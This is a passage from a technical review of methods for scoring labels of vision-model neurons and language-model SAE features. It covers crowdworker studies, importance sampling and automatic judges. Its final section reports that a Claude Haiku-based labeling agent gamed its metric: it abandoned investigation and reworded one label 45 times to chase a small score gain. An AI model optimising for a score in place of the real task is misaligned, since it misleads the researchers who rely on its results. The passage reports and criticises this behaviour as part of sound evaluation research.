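| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Only the last five passed. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over every cutoff for deciding that an input fits the label. Cosine similarity is like correlation, but without first subtracting the averages.

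Most of the failures come from units that rarely fire. Suppose a unit fires on 0.1% of images, and its label fits all of these and an equal number of others. The label wrongly predicts activity for half the images it fits, so its precision is 50%, its F1 is 0.67 and its correlation with the unit is 0.71. But its balanced accuracy is 99.95%, the average of its 100% accuracy on active images and 99.9% on inactive ones. The drop from a perfect score is too small to count. If the unit fired on 10% of images, balanced accuracy would fall to 94%, and the fault would be easy to see.

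This weakness affects EleutherAI's detection scores for SAE features, which used balanced accuracy. It also affects AUC, which Oikarinen and colleagues consider close to what the nine-model study measured.

Passing the two tests doesn't prove that a measure is good, and random damage may seem unlike the mistakes in real labels. The team therefore also replaced labels with broader categories that include them, and got nearly the same results. They then tested how consistently each measure scored correct labels above incorrect ones, mostly for output-layer units, whose function they knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, while recall scored 0.67. Cosine similarity also changes a lot if a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, so correlation has the best support of the 18 measures. The ranking could still be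 different for units in the middle of a network.

### Choosing which images people see

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested labels with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a label and 15 photographs, and selected the photographs that contained what the label named. They were told to look up any term they did not know, such as "ground beetle". They never saw the neuron's activations. The team treated the workers' selections as the label's predictions and calculated their correlation with the true activations.

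The photographs came from a set of 50,000 ImageNet images. Each judgment cost $0.004, so having three workers judge all 50,000 images would cost $600 for a single label. The team needed to estimate the correlation from a small sample, which is possible because a correlation is an average:

*ρ* = (1 ÷ *N*) Σ *āᵢ* *c̄ᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of images, *aᵢ* is the activation on image *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not. The bars mean that each value is measured in standard deviations from its average.

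Most concepts are too rare to test with randomly drawn images. A single ImageNet class accounts for 50 of the 50,000 images, so a random sample of 180 would contain none of them 84% of the time and would then give no information about the correlation.

Importance sampling solves this by drawing informative images more often and giving them less weight. If *q*(*i*) is the probability of drawing image *i*, the estimate from *n* draws is

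*ρ̂* = (1 ÷ *n*) Σ [(1 ÷ *N*) ÷ *q*(*i*)] *āᵢ* *c̄ᵢ*

The part in square brackets is the weight. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be at random counts one fiftieth as much.

For example, suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images contain a concept, and half of 180 draws come from those 100. Each of the 100 is then 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a random sample, so each of those draws gets a weight of 1/50. The 90 draws that show the concept have a total weight of 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8, and dividing by 180 gives 1%, the true share of images with the concept. The sample thus contains 90 examples of the concept, instead of the one or two expected at random, without distorting the estimate. The team used the same weights to estimate the average and standard deviation of *c*.

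The estimate varies least if *q*(*i*) is proportional to the size of *āᵢ* *c̄ᵢ*, the image's own contribution to the correlation. This favors images that contain the concept or activate the neuron strongly, and especially those that do both. The difficulty is that nobody knows which images contain the concept until people have judged them. The team therefore used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to guess. The final formula is

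*q*(*i*) = 0.8 × *q*ₛ(*i*) + 0.2 ÷ *N*

where *q*ₛ is the best distribution according to SigLIP's guesses. The second term gives every image some chance of being drawn, even if SigLIP has overlooked the concept in it. It also limits the weight of any image to 5, so a single unlikely draw can't dominate the estimate.

A wrong guess by SigLIP makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. *Beyond Top Activations* tested this effect on precision using 180 images for each of 2,048 neurons. For about half of the neurons, SigLIP could recognize the labeled concept almost perfectly, and importance sampling reduced the average error from 68% of the true correlation to 9%. For the tenth of neurons on which SigLIP did little better than chance, the error was 27% with or without importance sampling. The method therefore saves people the most work on concepts that a model can already recognize.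 Sampling images by activation alone, without guesses about the concept, still did much better than random sampling.

### Why a few mistakes matter

Workers sometimes mark the wrong images, and a small error rate does a lot of damage when a concept is rare. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), measured an error rate of 13% on five neurons with clear concepts, such as lizards. If 100 out of 10,000 images contain a concept, and a worker judges all of them with this error rate, the marks are as follows:

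| | Marked | Not marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images with the concept | 87 | 13 |
| 9,900 images without it | 1,287 | 8,613 |

Only 87 of the 1,374 marks are right, or 6%. Suppose the neuron fires on exactly those 100 images, so that the label is perfect. The correlation between marks and activations should be 1, but it is

(87 × 8,613 − 13 × 1,287) ÷ √(100 × 9,900 × 1,374 × 8,626) ≈ 0.21

Careless workers can therefore produce a low score even if the label is excellent. Importance sampling doesn't remove this problem, because it shows workers fewer images without the concept but gives each of those images more weight.

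The error rate was higher in the 2026 version, at about 23%. The team measured it on ten neurons, with nine workers judging 600 images for each. They used ImageNet's labels as the correct answers, though some of these may be wrong or ambiguous. If three workers each have a 23% error rate and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is wrong 13% of the time, so the table above also shows what a majority vote would give in the larger study.

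### Weighing the marks

An average or a majority vote ignores how rare the concept is. The team instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an image contains the concept, given the workers' marks. This requires a prior, which is the probability before anyone has looked at the image. With a prior *π* and an error rate *η*, the probability after two workers have both marked the image is

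(1 − *η*)² *π* ÷ [(1 − *η*)² *π* + *η*² (1 − *π*)]

The 2025 version used an error rate of 13% and a prior of 1%:

(0.87² × 0.01) ÷ (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.00757 ÷ 0.02430 ≈ 31%

The result is low, even though both workers agree, because only 1% of images contain the concept. Out of 10,000 images, both workers would mark about 76 of the 100 that contain the concept and about 167 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 76 of these 243 images, or 31%, contain it. If half of all images contained the concept, an image marked by both workers would have a 98% chance of containing it.

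If one worker marks the image and the other doesn't, their judgments cancel out and the probability stays at 1%. With Bayes' rule, two marks count 31 times as much as one, whereas with an average they would count only twice as much. This difference matters more than the exact prior, because correlation depends on the images' relative probabilities, not their overall level. In the 2026 version, any prior from 2% to 20% worked well.

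That version used a prior of 5%, an error rate of 23% and three workers per image. With these numbers, an image that all three workers mark has a 66% probability of containing the concept, and an image that only two mark has a 15% probability. A majority vote would treat both images as certain to contain it.

The formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently and equally often on every image. At an error rate of 23%, their agreement would then have a kappa of at most 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but in the test with ten neurons it was 0.395. Probably some images or concepts confused many workers at once, or workers missed concepts that were present and marked concepts that were absent at different rates. The team also tried a more flexible formula that lets the error rate vary between images and concepts, but its estimates were slightly less accurate.

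The team also tried a prior in which SigLIP supplies a separate probability for each image. This prior gave the most accurate estimates within the study's budget. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that importance sampling reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold, and that the Bayesian method reduced the number of judgments per image about threefold. Together, they cut the study's cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. The paper's 2025 version gave estimates of 30-fold and fivefold for these two savings. In that version, Bayes' rule with the same prior for every image did about as well as a majority vote, so the fivefold saving came from SigLIP's probabilities rather than from a better way of combining people's marks.

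### Five labeling methods

The team used these techniques to compare labels from five methods:

- **Linear Explanations** describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, and fits the weights to the neuron's activations on all images. SigLIP judges which images show each concept.
- **CLIP-Dissect** uses CLIP, another model that matches images with text, to find the concept that best fits the activations.
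- **INVERT** chooses from the names of the dataset's classes and groups of classes.
- **Describe-and-Dissect (DnD)** has a language model write a label from the neuron's top images.
- **MAIA** is a language-model agent that looks at top images, and can also create or edit images to test its ideas.

Linear Explanations and INVERT can combine several concepts in one label, but the study limited them to one. Each method labeled 100 randomly chosen neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B, both trained on ImageNet. Three workers judged 180 images for each of the resulting 1,000 labels. In the 2025 version, two workers had judged 90 images per label. The table shows the average correlation across both networks.

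| Method | 2025 version, average of both priors | 2026 version, same prior for every image | 2026 version, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DnD | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Even the best method had low scores. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Workers' mistakes lowered the scores, but they can't be the only reason, since Linear Explanations scored only 0.24 and 0.30 on the two networks when SigLIP, rather than workers, judged the images.

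Some neurons have no good one-concept label. For example, one neuron in ResNet-50 activates on both trains and invertebrates. The team found no neuron in that network with a very high score. Allowing Linear Explanations to use several concepts raised its score for ResNet-50 from 0.24 to 0.38 in the test without people. A few neurons in ViT-B scored above 0.5 with a single concept, including one that seems to activate only on ibexes and mountain goats.

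### Why the language models did not lead

MAIA and DnD, the two methods that use large language models, did no better than simpler ones, though they took far more computation. Labeling a whole layer of ResNet-50 would take about 255 hours with MAIA and five minutes with CLIP-Dissect.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that both methods concentrate on the strongest activations, so their labels are too specific to cover the weaker ones. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range. The second is that the language models were inconsistent. For some neurons MAIA wrote the best label, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but for others it wrote "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a worker could look for in a photograph.

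The first reason fits the argument about recall, since a method given only top images has no information about weaker activations. But the study didn't test either reason directly, for example by giving DnD images from the whole activation range. The task may also have put detailed labels at a disadvantage. Workers spent about 15 seconds on 15 images, and the team acknowledges that non-experts may judge simple labels more reliably than complex ones. More mistakes would lower a complex label's score even if the label was accurate.

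The result applies to older language models. MAIA used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and DnD used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the same year. The team expects these methods to do better on SAE features, because top examples should describe a feature more fully than they describe a neuron.

### How much of the score comes from people

The team used SigLIP to help choose the images that workers saw, to supply one of the two priors, and to pick the five methods from a longer list by running an automatic version of the test. Linear Explanations, which ranked first, had used SigLIP's outputs to build its labels. Oikarinen and Weng had also developed both Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, which ranked second.

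The choice of images is the least worrying of these because the weights correct for it. The prior is more worrying because it becomes part of the answer. In the 2025 version, SigLIP's probabilities could range from 0.1% to 99.9%, and at either extreme, two workers who agree with each other can't outweigh the prior. If SigLIP gives an image 99.9% and both workers leave it unmarked, the formula still gives 96%. If SigLIP gives 0.1% and both workers mark the image, the formula gives only 4%.

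The prior had a large effect on how far the winner, Linear Explanations, led CLIP-Dissect. For ViT-B in the 2026 version, the lead was 0.088 with the SigLIP prior but only 0.008 with a prior that was the same for every image. With that second prior, the lead was not statistically significant in either network (*p* = 0.06 and 0.43). Linear Explanations' lead over MAIA, DnD and INVERT was significant in both networks with either prior, so the finding that language models did not lead doesn't depend on SigLIP's probabilities.

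The team takes the similar rankings from people and from SigLIP alone as a sign that automatic evaluation is reliable, but part of this agreement arises because the scores from people use a SigLIP prior. With that prior, the average scores in the 2026 version rank the five methods in the same order as SigLIP alone. When every image gets the same prior instead, DnD moves from last place to third, though the differences among the lower three methods are small.

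Another experiment avoids these problems because it doesn't involve people or use SigLIP's probabilities as a prior. For each class in a new collection of images, the team found the neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then measured how well its activation distinguished that class from the others. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average AUC was 0.79 with labels from Linear Explanations, 0.76 with CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 with INVERT and 0.70 with DnD. Linear Explanations also came first on two other collections, though on one its lead over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.001. These results support ranking Linear Explanations first, but the experiment tested only the neurons whose labels were closest to the new class names, and it didn't include MAIA.

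The workers' marks alone were not very accurate, which is the reason to use a model. On the ten neurons with known answers, SigLIP without people was about as accurate as 800 human judgments per label combined with a uniform prior, and the main study collected only 540. The team recommends using the model alone when a study can collect fewer than 100 judgments per label, combining the model with people for 100 to 1,000, and using people alone above that. These thresholds come from labels that name ImageNet classes, most of which SigLIP recognizes well, so human judgments may help more with unusual labels.

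More careful raters would also reduce the need for a model. When three of the authors judged 150 images for each of the ten neurons, their agreement (kappa) was 0.77, about twice the workers' 0.395. In the main study, where many labels were less clear, the workers' kappa was only 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B.

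## Labels written by specialists that score below automatic ones

In most of the experiments with written labels, people judged or used automatically generated labels. In the fall 2025 round of SPAR, a mentored research program in AI safety, Parkhamchuk and Payne instead had interpretability researchers write labels for SAE features, then tested the labels with a language model. The researchers' labels scored far below automatic ones, although Parkhamchuk and Payne considered the researchers' descriptions better.

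### Nineteen faulty labels out of 50

The study began with automatic labels for the first 50 features of an SAE trained on Google's model Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the labels using Delphi, EleutherAI's labeling software. Parkhamchuk and Payne required each label to cover most of the feature's activations, stay accurate on edge cases, have clear boundaries, mention any clear effect on the model's output, and fit into one or two short sentences. They found that 19 labels failed at least one of these requirements.

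| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Describes the input when the effect on the output matters more | 7 | A description of input text for a feature that anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
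| Hard to read | 3 | 89 words listing weekdays and time ranges, for a feature that fires on dates and times in formal event announcements |

Choosing different examples does not easily prevent labels from being too broad or too narrow. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's top-activating examples often don't describe its other activations, while labels based on the whole range of activations can become too broad to mean much.

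Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) were faulty, but only nine clearly misdescribe when the feature fires, because they were wrong, too broad or too narrow. A label that is tedious to read can still predict activations accurately. With only 50 features, the true share of faulty labels could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. The count also depends on the researchers' own view of what each feature does.

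### Three sets of labels for 27 features

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to correct these faults. It also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it could look at weaker activations, test sentences it wrote itself and steer the model. For a feature that responds to recorded evidence, for example, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" alone activated the feature.

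The human specialists explored features on Neuronpedia, a website where they also tested prompts and steered the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged all three sets of labels by detection (picking the texts that activate the feature) and fuzzing (checking whether highlighted tokens activate it). The third measure, embedding, doesn't use a judge. A small model turns the label and the texts into lists of numbers, and the label scores well if its list is more similar to those of texts that activate the feature than to those of texts that don't.

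| Labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

If the three sets of labels were equally good, the researchers' labels would have come first on about nine of the 27 features, so their low scores are very unlikely to be due to chance. The sample is too small to show whether Delphi's labels are better than the agent's. All the features come from one layer of one model, and a different judge might have produced a much smaller gap. In OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 neurons, labels from human contractors scored higher than GPT-4's.

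### The "so far" feature

For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The researchers described the feature as firing on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their label scored 59%.

Anyone who applied both labels literally would give the same answer on nearly every text. The answers would differ only on texts that contain "thus far" or "to date" but not "so far", and the longer label would lose points only if the feature were inactive on those. If the score is balanced accuracy, as in EleutherAI's early tests, losing 38.5 points this way would require at least 77% of the inactive texts to contain "thus far" or "to date", which randomly chosen texts almost never do.

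Even if the researchers were wrong about the two extra phrases, that can't explain the low score. The judge must have misapplied the label, either by rejecting texts with "so far" or by accepting unrelated ones. A judge that correctly rejected every inactive text but accepted only 18% of the active ones would score 59%. Perhaps the details about single tokens caused the errors, since in detection the judge classifies only whole texts.

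The researchers also had little to gain from being thorough in this example. Delphi's label was already within 2.5 points of a perfect score, so mentioning "thus far" and "to date" could add at most 2.5 points.

### Four possible explanations

**The researchers' labels may be less accurate.** *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that expert explanations of model components can be subjective or incomplete. One of the researchers' labels, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An irrelevant label should score about 50% on a balanced test, so the judge seems to have mostly picked the wrong texts. The researchers may have had the pattern backwards, or the judge may have counted different uses as nonstandard. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the label was accurate in manual tests, but people testing their own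 idea may mostly try sentences that fit it.

**The labels may be accurate but hard for the judge to apply.** Parkhamchuk and Payne favor this explanation for the low human scores, and the "so far" feature supports it. The embedding scores also support it, because the researchers' labels scored only 1.6 points lower on that measure. Their labels evidently named roughly the right subject, though similarity is a crude measure that may not reflect a wrong condition or exception. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the automatic labels, so their style may have been easier for it to apply.

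Wording alone is unlikely to account for a gap of 27 points on detection. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels, stable differences between features accounted for 82% of the variation in detection scores for one language model and 93% for another. For fuzzing, the figures were only 24% and 27%. But a simple label stays simple when paraphrased, so their experiment doesn't show how well a judge applies a label with added conditions.

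**The test texts may favor simple labels.** The researchers tried to cover weak activations, which were much noisier than the top examples. If the inactive texts are unrelated to the feature, a label that ignores weak activations loses little. This explains why the added detail helps so little, but not why it lowers scores so much. Clues in the highlighting don't explain this well either. Chen found that the current version of Delphi always highlights the same position in inactive fuzzing examples. A judge could use this clue with any label, but Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently made little use of it with the researchers' labels.

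**The features may have no clean description.** Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that this limits how high any label can score. They grouped the features by how much of their total activation comes from a single token. The best label averaged 92% where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 77% where no token accounted for a tenth. But this can't explain why two labels for the same feature score so differently. The researchers' labels scored 19.5 points below Delphi's on the most concentrated features, which should be the easiest to describe, and 16.7 points below on the most diffuse, though each of these groups has only five features.

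Other evidence for a limit is mixed. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite Tian and colleagues as finding that most interpretable features often fail to fire on similar text, but Tian and colleagues found this for only 6% of the features with good label scores. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports that agents that ran experiments and revised their labels predicted difficult features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. Some features that seem to have no clean description may therefore need a better label.

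### Having people use both sets of labels

The study could separate these explanations by giving both sets of labels to people who don't know who wrote them. Each person would see one label per feature and predict activations on the texts the judge saw, plus some similar texts that don't activate the feature.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The researchers' labels are less accurate | People also predict worse from them |
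| The judge can't apply them | People predict about as well from them as from Delphi's, or better |
| The test texts favor simple labels | The researchers' labels do better on near misses than on the original texts |
| The features have no clean description | People predict poorly from both sets |

People might also struggle with long labels, so a low score for the researchers' labels would not prove them wrong. Someone would still have to check each disputed claim, for example by running sentences with "thus far" through the model. For features that nobody predicts well, Paulo and Belrose's intruder test could show whether the activating texts have anything visible in common.

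An easier first step would be to repeat the scoring with a more capable judge than Claude Haiku 4.5. If the researchers' labels then scored much higher while Delphi's scored the same, the problem would lie mainly with the original judge. Twenty-seven features would probably be enough to detect a change that large, but not a change of a few points.

### Labels for what a feature does to the output

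One of the researchers' labels scored badly for a different reason, which is that it described the next token instead of the input text. It described a feature as anticipating "the next token being related to applications" and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input text scored 85.5%.

A judge who uses the researchers' label to predict activations has to work out what the model expects next at every point in a text. The expected word may never appear. For example, the model might expect "app" after "download the", but the text continues with "report". In fuzzing, the judge could see "the" highlighted, which has nothing to do with applications. A label can therefore correctly describe what a feature does and still be nearly useless for predicting when it fires.

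Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to write such labels. One calculates which tokens the feature promotes directly from its direction *v*:

*w* = *W* LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and *W* is the grid of weights that turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The tokens with the highest values in *w* are the ones the feature promotes most. A language model reads the tokens with the highest and lowest values and summarizes them in a label. The other method raises the feature's activation on 32 random passages and records which tokens' scores change most.

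The text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes can complement each other. One feature in the study fires on text about business competition and promotes words related to war. Together, these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each label two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the label and five unrelated ones, and the label passed if the fitting sentences activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, each written with a different feature raised, and tried to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

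They tested features from the same family of Gemma 2 SAEs that Parkhamchuk and Payne used. Labels based on activating text passed the output test for 49% of features, and labels based on promoted tokens for 57%. Labels based on activating text did better on the input test, passing for about 57%. When the label writer saw both kinds of evidence, the input pass rate rose to 67%, so information about a feature's output can also help describe when it fires.

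Delphi's label has a detection score of 85.5%, which suggests that it predicts activations well and only leaves out the feature's effect, although Parkhamchuk and Payne call the automatic labels for output features wrong. Scoring prediction and effect separately would show both facts. *FADE* (2025) takes this approach with four measures, including one for the feature's causal role, and reports that methods relying on a single measure often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions.

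### Writing labels for the score

The agent could steer the model to see how a feature affects the output, but it rarely did, because the results didn't raise its detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. For one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then stopped investigating and reworded its label 45 times to try to get a 2% improvement.

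A gain that small may be due to chance. If 45 wordings were equally good and chance shifted each score independently by about three points, the highest score would be, on average, more than six points above the true value. The same problem affects a simple script that tried several labeling strategies for each feature and kept the highest-scoring label. The script outscored both Delphi and the agent, but picking the highest score favors lucky labels as well as good ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that every approach they tried drifted toward gaming the score.

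Selection also makes a more favorable result hard to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent revise labels for Gemma 2 features up to four times. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote the labels. But with four revisions and one original, a revision would come first 80% of the time if all five labels were equally good and their rankings independent. That figure would be lower if the revisions resembled one another, as they often did.

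The ranking also used the same seven measures that had guided the revisions. A fairer test would let the agent choose its final label first, then compare that label with the original on new texts, using a judge the agent had never consulted.
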